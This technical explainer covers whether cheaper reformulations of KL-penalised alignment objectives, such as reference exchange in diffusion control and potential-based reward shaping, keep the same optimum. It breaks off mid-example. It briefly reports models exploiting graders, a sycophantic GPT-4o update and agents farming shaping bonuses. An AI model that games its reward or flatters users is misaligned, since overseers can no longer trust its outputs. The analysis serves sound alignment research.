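# Checking that cheaper reformulations of an alignment objective keep the same optimum

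## The objective, its optimum and what "the same optimum" can mean

A generative model, such as one that writes text or draws images, first learns to imitate a large body of data. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further so that its outputs suit what people want, which is not always what the data contain. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any output. This score is the reward, r. The developers then adjust the generative model so that its outputs score higher.

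Optimising the reward alone works badly because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and hard optimisation tends to find outputs that score well because the approximation is wrong. This is called reward hacking. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning. The intended objective is the reward minus this penalty. Optimising it exactly often takes too much computation, so researchers train on a reformulation that uses a different loss, a rough estimate of the penalty, or a simpler random process in place of the reference model. Each reformulation raises the question of whether its best policy is still the best under the intended objective, which can often be answered with algebra.

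### The objective for language models

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Reinforcement learning has a general word, policy, for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the model is the policy, π, and the answer is the action. With π_ref for the reference model, the intended objective for one prompt is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref).

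The first term is the average reward of answers drawn from π. The second contains the KL divergence, which is the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The divergence is zero when π and π_ref are identical and grows as π gives more probability to answers that π_ref rarely produces. β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence. Developers average J over many prompts, but each prompt has its own optimum.

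Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this objective to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They folded the penalty into the reward, so the reward for an answer y becomes r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). They used the penalty to encourage varied output and to keep the policy near the range where the reward model is valid. In tasks where the raters judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add a reason that applies even when the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, which is rarely what people want from a model.

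Training moves the model's weights in small steps along the gradient, the list of the objective's derivatives with respect to each weight. Drawing a random answer is not a differentiable step, so developers use a policy gradient. They draw answers from the current model, multiply the gradient of each answer's log-probability by that answer's penalised reward, and average the results. This makes answers with above-average penalised reward more likely. In practice, the reward is usually given at the end of the answer, while the penalty is a running sum over its tokens, the word fragments the model produces one by one (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

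### The objective for diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model turns noise into a sample in many steps. A forward process gradually corrupts data into noise, and the model learns to reverse it, passing through the same intermediate distributions. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a full account. A flow model learns a velocity field that carries a sample along a smooth path from noise to data. Once the starting noise is fixed, a plain flow model has no randomness, which is awkward for reinforcement learning because a policy gradient needs random choices to compare.

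*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by adding fresh noise at every step and adjusting the velocity to compensate, so that the distribution at each moment is unchanged. Each step then becomes an action. The policy takes the prompt, the time and the half-finished image as input and samples a slightly cleaner image. Only the finished image receives a reward. The penalty is a sum of KL divergences, one per step, between the fine-tuned model's step and the reference model's. Because the steps are Gaussian, each divergence is a weighted squared difference between the two models' velocities. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) uses the same kind of objective.

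For an image model, the per-step penalties add up to a divergence between path measures (the probability laws of whole trajectories), given the starting noise. This is not the same as the divergence between the two models' finished images, because an image does not record the steps that produced it. The distinction does not arise for language models, because a text answer contains every token the model drew.

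### Deriving the optimum

The best policy under J has a closed form, and the derivation takes a few lines. Write the reward as β log exp(r/β) and put everything under one average:

J(π) = −β E_π[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ) ].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantity in the denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Call its sum Z, and divide by it to obtain a proper distribution:

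π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting this back gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π* is the unique maximiser and the maximum value is β log Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof for each prompt separately, and Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) state the same identity for whole multi-turn conversations in *DRIFT*.

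The result requires Z to be finite, which is always true when the set of answers is finite or the reward has an upper bound (Dymetman, 2026, *Exponential families from a single KL identity*). Dymetman also traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and says that fine-tuning researchers largely rediscovered it.

π* is the tilted distribution: the reference, reweighted towards high reward. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. An answer to which the reference gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Some papers attach the weight to the reward rather than to the penalty, and their reward multiplier equals 1/β.

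The identity also implies that the objective value of any policy π is exactly β KL(π, π*) below the optimal value. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states this as a standard fact.

### A two-answer example

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, with rewards 1 and 0. Let β be 0.5, and suppose the reference gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The weight on A is 0.5 × exp(2), or 3.695, and the weight on B is 0.5. Their sum is Z = 4.195, so π* gives A a probability of 0.881.

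| Policy | Probability of A | Average reward | KL from reference | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Optimum π* | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| Always A | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.653 |

"Always A" earns the most reward but has a lower objective value than π*, because raising the probability of A from 0.881 to 1 adds more penalty than reward.

If the reference instead gives A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.9, with everything else unchanged, the weights become 0.739 and 0.9, and π* gives A a probability of 0.451. B is now more likely, although A has the higher reward. *GARDO* (2025) states the general rule that, under the optimum, the ratio of two samples' probabilities is their ratio under the reference times exp(reward difference/β). Here that factor is exp(2), about 7.4, which is too small to offset the reference's nine-to-one odds in favor of B. The intended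 optimum therefore depends on both the reference and the reward, so a reformulation that replaces the reference without correcting for the change will generally have a different optimum.

### What "equivalent" can mean

Papers call a reformulation "equivalent" to the intended objective in several senses, and the differences matter more than the shared word suggests.

| Claim | What has to match | What follows |
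|---|---|---|
| Equal objectives | The two differ by a constant, for every policy | Equal gradients, and the same best policy overall and in every model class |
| Equal gradients | The derivatives agree at every setting of the weights | Equal objectives up to a constant, over the policies that the weights can represent |
| Same best policy overall | π* maximises both when every distribution is a candidate | The same final distribution, if training gets there |
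| Same best policy in a class | One policy maximises both among those that the model can represent | Nothing about policies outside the class |
| Same fixed point | The update rule leaves π* unchanged | Nothing about training that starts elsewhere |
| Same path measure | Whole trajectories have the same probabilities | The same final distribution |
| Same final distribution | Finished samples have the same probabilities | Nothing about the route |

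"Best policy" here means the whole distribution. Older work in reinforcement learning often requires only that the best action stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which changes of reward each standard allows. Doubling both rewards in the example keeps A as the better answer but raises its optimal probability from 0.881 to 0.982.

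The gradients of two objectives have to agree at every setting of the weights, not just at one. KL(π, π_ref) and KL(π_ref, π) both have their minimum, and a zero gradient, at π = π_ref, so as penalties on their own they share an optimum. Once a reward is added, their optima differ. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) gives the optimum for the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref, π), as β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is set so that the probabilities sum to one. In the two-answer example, the reversed penalty gives A a probability of 0.809 instead of 0.881 with the even reference, and 0.585 instead of 0.451 with the reference at (0.1, 0.9). The error changes direction, so reversing the penalty is not equivalent to making it uniformly weaker or stronger.

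Two objectives can have the same optimum over all distributions but different optima within a model class. A real model can represent only some policies, and π* may not be among them. The loss KL(π*, π), which reverses the order of the arguments in the identity for J, is minimised by π* over all distributions. But if the model class contains only the reference (0.5, 0.5) and "always A", the loss and the intended objective select different policies. The intended objective selects "always A", which scores 0.653 against 0.5 for the reference. The reversed loss selects the reference, where it is 0.328, because it is infinite for "always A", which gives B zero probability. Mu and colleagues prove that the two orders share their minimisers when π* is realizable, meaning that the model class contains it. They also prove that the two divergences nearly agree for policies close to π*, with a gap that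 shrinks as the cube of the distance. This gives some reassurance for a large model that can get close to π*, but not for the two-policy class above.

The converse fails in the same toy class. Maximising reward with no penalty selects "always A" there, as J does, but it also selects "always A" over all policies, where J's optimum chooses A with probability 0.881. Only an objective that ranks every pair of policies as J does keeps J's optimum in every class.

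**An unstable fixed point.** A policy's log-odds are the logarithm of A's probability over B's. With the even reference, the optimum has log-odds of 2. An update rule that doubles the distance from 2 at every step leaves the optimum where it is, but a run that starts from the reference, at 0, goes to −2 and then to −6, where A has a probability of 0.002. A gradient step that is far too large behaves much like this rule, and milder versions occur in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two schedules, one that periodically resets the reference to the current policy and one that keeps the old reference and lowers β to match. If every stage converges, the two have the same optimal policy at each stage. The resets still gave better results, so methods with the same optimum can perform differently in practice.

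Two processes can produce the same distribution of final samples but have different path measures, meaning different distributions over whole trajectories. Suppose two processes each start with a fair coin toss. In the first, the final coin copies the starting one, and in the second, it is tossed afresh. Both processes give half heads and half tails at the start and at the end, but the copying process never produces heads followed by tails. The KL divergence from the copying process to the tossing process is log 2, or 0.693, over paths and zero over final results. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) show that deterministic and noisy samplers for one flow model likewise have the same distribution at every moment but different path measures. They also prove that when the finished sample depends on the starting noise, a per-step penalty can lead a diffusion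 model away from the tilted distribution even if the optimisation is perfect.

### Why the question matters for alignment

The penalty is often the main safeguard against an imperfect reward, and its effect on the optimum is exponential. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that rarely produces bad outputs and a cheap judge that mistakenly scores them higher than good ones. As an illustration, suppose the reference produces bad outputs 1% of the time and the judge favours them by 1 point. The exact optimum then produces bad outputs 7% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. If a reformulation weakens the penalty unnoticed, a tolerable flaw in the judge can therefore make bad outputs the model's normal behaviour.

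A change in the optimum may not show up during training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that a widespread way of adding an estimated penalty to the loss trains stably even though its gradient is biased and it does not optimise the stated objective.

The headline score may not reveal a missing penalty either. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and places. Accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without the penalty. On a measure of image quality that the reward did not include, the original model scored 4.07, the model trained with the penalty 4.01, and the model trained without it 2.77. When they trained on a human-preference score instead, the quality measures held up even without the penalty, but different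 starting noise led to nearly identical pictures. An evaluator who checked only the reward in either experiment, or only quality in the second, would have passed a model trained without the penalty.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced noticeable gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL term, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem once it had finished. A more recent case involved the reward rather than the KL penalty. Lambert's lecture slides on OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 describe how a new signal from user feedback outweighed the primary rewards, while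 offline benchmarks looked good and test users preferred the result.

A penalty can also be too strong. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without regularisation exploited its grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A heavier KL penalty suppressed this but kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost.

The intended objective may itself be inadequate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports runs that used a weak language model as the judge and penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. A reformulation with exactly the same optimum would have done no better, because the fault was in r.

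## Exchanging the reference and correcting the cost

A developer can train against a different reference and still reach the intended optimum, because a correction to the reward can cancel the resulting change in the penalty. This is useful when the other reference requires less computation, such as when a simple random process replaces a large pretrained image model. The correction is a single logarithm, but it works only if the two references share certain features.

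### The correction for a single answer

Let q be another distribution over the same answers. The logarithm inside the penalty splits in two:

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = log(π(y)/q(y)) + log(q(y)/π_ref(y)).

Averaging under π and substituting into J gives

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) + β log(π_ref(y)/q(y)) ] − β KL(π, q).

The right-hand side is an ordinary penalised objective with q as its reference and a corrected reward. It equals the original objective for every policy, so the two have the same optimum in every model class. The correction rewards answers that q produces too rarely and penalises those it produces too often.

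In the two-answer example, β is 0.5 and the original reference is even. Take q to be (0.1, 0.9).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Correction, β log(π_ref/q) | 0.805 | −0.294 |
| Corrected reward | 1.805 | −0.294 |
| q × exp(corrected reward/β) | 3.695 | 0.5 |

The last row has the same two weights as the original problem, so A's optimal probability is again 0.881. Without the correction, the optimal probability is 0.451, and this policy scores 0.448 on the intended objective. The untrained reference scores 0.500, so perfect training on the uncorrected objective would be worse than no training. A correction with the wrong sign doubles the error in the log-odds and gives A a probability of 0.084.

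Adding the same constant to every answer's correction does not change the optimum, so a developer needs to know the ratio π_ref/q only up to a constant factor. Methods that differentiate the reward with respect to the sample need only the gradient of the log ratio.

The same ratio appears in a change of measure, which rewrites an average under one distribution as a weighted average under another: E_ref[f(y)] = E_q[f(y) π_ref(y)/q(y)]. To estimate the reference's average reward from samples of q, we weight each A by 5 and each B by 5/9. This gives 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5, the correct value.

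### Where the new reference must be positive

Now suppose q always produces A. The correction for B is then infinite, and so is KL(π, q) for any policy π that ever produces B. The corrected objective for these policies is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The only policy with a defined value is "always A", which is not the optimum, and no finite bonus can fix this.

The exchange therefore requires q to be positive wherever π_ref is positive, a condition called absolute continuity of π_ref with respect to q. The converse is unnecessary. If q gives positive probability to an answer that has zero probability under π_ref, the correction is minus infinity and the optimum also gives that answer zero probability, as intended. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which uses the same objective to model planning, states the related condition that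 the policy must be zero wherever the default policy is zero.

A tiny probability satisfies the condition, but training may still never find the optimum. If q produces B once in a million answers, the corrected reward for B is 6.56 and the optimum is exactly right. But a learner that starts from q and draws 10,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of seeing B, and it cannot receive the bonus unless it does.

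### Control cost as a divergence between paths

For a diffusion model, the object that corresponds to an answer is a whole path from noise to finished sample. Write X_t for the state at time t, with noise at t = 0 and the finished sample at t = 1. The fine-tuned model follows a stochastic differential equation,

dX_t = ( b(X_t, t) + σ(t) u(X_t, t) ) dt + σ(t) dW_t.

Here b is the base drift and u is the control, the push that fine-tuning adds. W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk, and the noise coefficient σ sets its strength. Over a short time h, the state moves by h(b + σu) plus Gaussian noise of variance hσ². Setting u to zero gives the reference process.

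Stochastic optimal control looks for the u that minimises

E[ ½ ∫ |u(X_t, t)|² dt + g(X_1) ],

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and the terminal cost g is −r/β. Multiplying by −β turns this into the average reward minus β times the control cost. The control problem is therefore a KL-penalised objective if the control cost is a KL divergence. In one dimension, and for two processes with the same starting point, three steps show that it is:

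1. From a state x, the uncontrolled process moves to a Gaussian with mean x + hb and variance hσ². The control shifts the mean by hσu and leaves the variance alone.
2. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. Here that is (hσu)²/(2hσ²) = hu²/2, and σ cancels.
3. The log-probability of a path is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the divergence between the path measures is the average sum of the step divergences. As h shrinks, this sum becomes E[½ ∫ u² dt].

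Domingo-Enrich and colleagues work through this limit and also prove the result directly in continuous time, using Girsanov's theorem. The theorem concerns two processes that have the same starting point and noise coefficient but different drifts, and it gives the ratio of the probabilities that they assign to a path. Along a path of the controlled process, the log of the controlled probability over the uncontrolled one is

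∫ u dW + ½ ∫ |u|² dt.

The first integral averages to zero because each increment of noise is independent of the control applied up to that moment. What remains is the control cost. (One line in the limiting argument of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues has the opposite sign, which would make a KL divergence negative. Their direct proof has the correct one.)

Their version of the theorem assumes that both equations have unique strong solutions, meaning that each realisation of the noise determines exactly one path. The formula divides the change in drift by σ, so the drift can change only in directions that have noise. Textbook versions also limit the size of the control, commonly through Novikov's sufficient condition that exp(½ ∫ |u|² dt) has a finite average.

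If the two processes start from different distributions, the path divergence also includes the divergence between those distributions, which the control cost omits. For two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by 0.5, this extra term is 0.125.

### Why the noise coefficient cannot change

A change in drift adds a divergence proportional to h at each of the 1/h steps, so the total stays finite. But if one process has a noise coefficient σ and the other has 1.1σ, the divergence at each step from the noisier process to the other is ½(1.21 − 1 − log 1.21), or about 0.0097, however short the step. The total is 0.39 for 40 steps and 9.7 for 1,000 steps, and it grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

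In continuous time, a single path is enough to identify its noise coefficient. If we divide the path into n steps and add up the squared movements, then for a constant σ the total approaches σ² as n grows, with a relative error of about √(2/n). The drift makes no difference in the limit. Processes with coefficients σ and 1.1σ therefore produce paths in two disjoint sets, each with probability one under its own process and zero under the other, so their path measures are mutually singular. This violates the absolute continuity that the discrete identity required, and no log ratio exists to serve as a correction.

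A real sampler takes finitely many steps, so software will still return a finite number for the divergence. But a penalty built on that number would grow each time a developer refined the sampler by adding steps.

A related restriction appears in Kappen's (2005) *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, where the noise covariance must be proportional to the inverse of the control cost matrix. Control is therefore lightly penalized in noisy directions and impossible in noiseless ones. The equation above satisfies this restriction because σ multiplies both the control and the noise. In one dimension, the constant of proportionality λ is the noise variance times the control cost coefficient, and it has the same role as β. Raising the noise variance by a fifth while keeping that coefficient fixed therefore raises the effective penalty weight by a fifth, and it also changes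 the reference process.

Kappen uses a drunken spider walking home past a lake to show how noise changes the optimum. A sober spider should take the short route over a narrow bridge, but a drunken one should walk around the lake, because its random swaying would probably make it fall off the bridge. The costs are the same in both cases and only the noise differs.

The extreme case is to remove the noise altogether, as Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) do in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, because deterministic sampling suits modern flow models and trains faster. They state that the result is no longer exactly the tilted distribution, but the method may still be a good one. Without noise, two different drifts generally send the same starting point along different paths, so the divergence between path measures is infinite and the squared control is no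 longer a KL penalty, though it still regularises. Guo and colleagues also try higher powers of the control in its place.

### Computing the optimum

The value function V(x, t) is the lowest expected future cost from state x at time t. Finding it normally means solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a nonlinear partial differential equation that becomes intractable in high dimensions. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, showed that for this class of problems the value function is an average over the uncontrolled process. In the notation used here,

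V(x, t) = −log E_base[ exp(−g(X_1)) | X_t = x ].

The derivation substitutes V = −log ψ. Optimising over u gives the original equation a squared gradient of V, and the substitution produces a second squared gradient from the noise term, with the opposite sign. The two cancel exactly when the noise covariance is proportional to the inverse control cost, leaving an equation that is linear in ψ. Kappen traces the logarithmic substitution to Schrödinger and its first use in control theory to Wendell Fleming.

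*The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) describes a more direct route through the KL divergence. If g = −r/β and the starting point is fixed, the control problem has the same form as J, with whole paths in place of answers. The derivation of the tilted distribution then applies unchanged, and the value at the start is −log Z.

Kappen's result requires that the control enter the drift linearly and the cost quadratically, and that the noise not depend on the state or the control. The average of exp(−g) must also be finite and positive. *Meshless discretization of LQ-type stochastic control problems* (2013) establishes this in its setting by showing that the value function is bounded. For fine-tuning, a bounded reward guarantees it.

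If the value function V is differentiable in x, the best control is u*(x, t) = −σ(t)ᵀ ∇V(x, t), which pushes in the direction in which the expected future cost falls fastest. For example, a one-dimensional process that starts at 0, with no base drift and σ = 1, produces finished samples that follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If r(x)/β = x, then V(x, t) = −x − (1 − t)/2, so the best control is 1 everywhere and the finished samples have mean 1 and variance 1. Multiplying the original Gaussian density by exp(x) and normalising gives the same distribution.

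Most problems have no such formula, so Kappen estimates the average by simulating the uncontrolled process. His test case is a particle that must pass through one of two slits in a wall. With 100,000 paths, the estimated cost was off by up to about 6, because most paths hit the wall and contributed nothing. He then simulated a process that steers towards the slits and corrected each path's weight for the change of process. With 100 paths per starting position, the largest error was about 0.1. Both estimators have the same target, so the choice of sampling process affected only how much computation an accurate answer took.

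**Discrete states.** In 2006, Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, found the same structure in problems with finitely many states. The controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and pays the KL divergence from the uncontrolled probabilities p_ij, plus a cost c(i) for being in state i. With z(i) = exp(−V(i)), the equation for the optimum becomes linear:

z(i) = exp(−c(i)) Σ_j p_ij z(j).

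The best probability of moving from i to j is p_ij z(j), normalised over j. If p_ij is zero, the probability of that move must stay zero. For problems with no fixed end time, Todorov assumes that state costs are non-negative and that every state can reach a cost-free absorbing state, where the process stops. Problems with a fixed number of steps have an equivalent equation that runs backwards from the final cost.

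The fixed-length version describes a language model that writes one token at a time. For an unfinished text, z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model gives two possible first tokens, A and B, equal probability. The reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability after A, and always 0.5 after B. The average reward is 0.5 in both cases, but z is 4.195 after A and 2.718 after B, so the optimum gives A a probability of 0.607. A value model that predicted average reward would miss this preference for A because it would rate the two tokens equally.

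Todorov also uses these problems to approximate ordinary ones, in which the controller has a fixed set of actions. He chooses the uncontrolled probabilities and state costs so that every original action keeps its exact cost and effect. In a grid world with random costs, the optimal values of the two problems correlated closely (R² = 0.986), but they were lower in the new problem because its controller could choose probabilities that no original action produced. Matching the cost of every existing option therefore does not preserve the optimum if the reformulation adds new options.

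*Discrete Adjoint Matching* (So, Karrer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to text models that change tokens at random moments. The best rate of jumping from text x to text y is the base rate times exp(V(x) − V(y)), so a jump that the base model never makes remains impossible. An exact calculation would sum over every possible text, about 10^300 for 100 positions and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. The method estimates the sum from samples instead.

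### Exchanging the drift

In the one-dimensional example, replacing the driftless reference with one that drifts at −1 gives finished samples with mean −1. The log of the new final density over the old one is −x − ½. The corrected terminal cost is this log ratio minus r/β, which equals −2x − ½.

| | Drift of reference | Best control | Total drift | Control cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
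| Original problem | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| New drift, corrected cost | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| New drift, uncorrected cost | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The corrected problem has a different best control and control cost, but the controlled process is the same. Comparing only the controls would wrongly suggest that the optimum had moved. Without the correction, the best controlled process has no drift, so training would produce the original, untuned model.

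A correction based on final densities does not always preserve the distribution of whole paths. Consider a reference that drifts at +1 for the first half of the time and −1 for the second half. Its finished samples have the same distribution as those of the driftless process, so the log ratio is zero and the terminal cost needs no correction. The best control is again 1, and the finished samples have the intended distribution, but the average state halfway through is 1 instead of 0.5. This exchange keeps the optimum if the intended penalty applies to finished samples, but not if it applies to whole paths. In that case, the new process has a total cost of 0 under the original objective, compared with −0.5 for the true optimum.

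The correction must generally be the log ratio of path probabilities to keep the path measure, and Girsanov's theorem gives this ratio. For the constant drift of −1, the ratio depends only on the final state, so the terminal correction was already complete. Even the weaker guarantee for finished samples assumes that the starting point is fixed or that the finished sample does not depend on the starting noise.

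### Checking a claimed exchange

A paper that replaces one reference process with another should allow a reader to verify four things.

| What to check | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Both processes have the same noise coefficient at every time | The path measures are mutually singular and no correction exists |
| The new reference is positive wherever the old one is | The new optimum excludes some outcomes that the intended one allows |
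| Both processes have the same starting law | The control cost omits part of the path divergence |
| The cost includes log(new density/old density), with the right sign and scale | Training tilts the new reference instead of the old one |

On the reward scale, the correction in the last row is β log(old density/new density). Papers with a reward multiplier usually use the cost scale, where the log ratio has no coefficient.

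*Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Shin, Shin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the drift of a pretrained image model with a linear one. The two processes have the same noise coefficient, and both start from a standard Gaussian. The linear process ends in another Gaussian, whose density is positive everywhere, and the terminal cost contains the required log ratio. The exchange passes all four checks, on the usual assumption that the pretrained model reproduces its data distribution exactly. The final Gaussian does not resemble a distribution of images, but this does no harm because training draws its samples from the model being fine-tuned.

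Shin and colleagues also fine-tuned SANA 1.0, an image model with 1.6 billion parameters, with and without the correction. The reward was PickScore, a learned measure of human preference. The score rose from 21.33 to 23.30 with the correction but only to 21.68 without it, less than a fifth of the gain. Because developers must estimate the correction in practice, the researchers also added random noise to the estimated gradient of the pretrained model's log density. Noise a tenth as large as the gradient left the score at 23.31, and noise half as large lowered it to 22.85. This shows that the method tolerates random noise in the correction. It doesn't show that the method tolerates bias, because a consistent error in the log ratio would not average out over many training samples, as random errors partly do.

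## Changes to the reward that leave the best policy alone

Replacing the reference moves the optimum unless the reward changes to match, but some changes to the reward need no correction. A learner rewarded only at the end of a long task may try many times before it receives any reward. Developers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which researchers call reward shaping. This can speed up learning, but it can also give the learner a different task.

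Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on half of each lap and lost none on the other half.

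### A loop that pays more than finishing

In a sequential decision problem, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to the next state s′. A discount factor γ multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. Without a KL penalty, the best policy is the one with the highest average return.

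Suppose an agent in state A can only move to state B. From B, it can finish with a reward of 1 or return to A with no reward. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and add a bonus of 0.3 for each move from A to B. An agent that starts at B and loops forever collects the bonus on every second step, which is worth 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.42, more than the 1 it would get by finishing.

| Plan, starting from B | Original reward | With flat bonus | With potential-based bonus |
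|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Return to A once, then finish | 0.81 | 1.08 | 0.477 |
| Loop forever | 0 | 1.42 | −0.333 |

The last column uses a bonus that also penalizes the agent for leaving B. It lowers every plan's original value by 0.333, so finishing is again the best plan.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this kind of bonus in 1999. The developer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and adds

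F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. In the loop example, Φ is 0 at A, 1/3 at B and 0 at the end. Moving from A to B still earns 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, but leaving B costs 1/3, whichever way the agent goes.

To see why this works in general, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that passes through the states s_0, s_1, ..., s_N:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

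Every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the last state's term is zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains, and nothing the agent does can change it. Now let Q(s, a) be the action value, meaning the average return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The same sum, started from s, gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays best. Klassen's slides derive this from the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal action value as the average of the immediate reward plus γ times the best value at the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward.

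Because the identity holds for any policy, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum still falls 0.1 short after shaping. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) draw this conclusion and trace the result to Porteus's 1975 work. If the policy does not affect where episodes start, the two objectives differ by the same constant for every policy, which is the strongest kind of equivalence.

Klassen points out that the optimal value function would make a good potential. In the loop example, it is 0.9 at A and 1 at B. The shaped reward is then zero for moving from A to B and for finishing, and −0.19 for returning to A, so the mistake shows up after a single step. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms, a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as a learner that has no bonus but starts with the potential added to its action values.

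The potential may also change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a potential based on a prediction of how much more text a language model will write. This prediction depends on the current policy, so the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if developers update the prediction and the policy together. The cancellation still works within an episode as long as each state has the same potential when the agent arrives as when it leaves. Developers can ensure this by holding Φ fixed while they compute an episode's bonuses. Reusing stored experience needs more care, because it can mix bonuses from different versions of Φ.

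### What an ending requires

In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero. In a finite episode, it remains and depends on the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with zero reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99.

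Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state where an episode stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last step's bonus to zero instead, but this only moves the problem back one state. Recent papers on language-model agents, such as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) and *HarnessMDP* (2026), include the zero-potential condition in their theorems.

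Adding a constant c to every step's reward can change the best policy because it breaks the condition. It is the same as shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, including the last, where the potential should be zero. In the loop example, adding 0.2 per step makes finishing from B worth 1.2 and looping worth 2. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same problem in rewards that language models write for other learners, where repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which policy is best.

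### Time limits that are not endings

Developers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can start again somewhere else. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the correct way to handle these stops depends on the intended objective. If the real task has a time limit, the agent's input needs to include the time remaining. If the limit exists only for training, the algorithm should count the reward the agent would have earned after the stop, which it can estimate from a learned value function. This is called bootstrapping.

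If training cuts an episode off at step T and treats the cutoff as a true ending, it counts all later reward as zero. The return from step t then omits γ^(T−t) V(s_T), where V is the value function. Like a shaping potential left over at the end of an episode, the missing term depends on the agent's final state, so it can change the best policy.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid with one goal that gives a reward of 50 and another that gives 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying put gives 0, and episodes last at most three steps.

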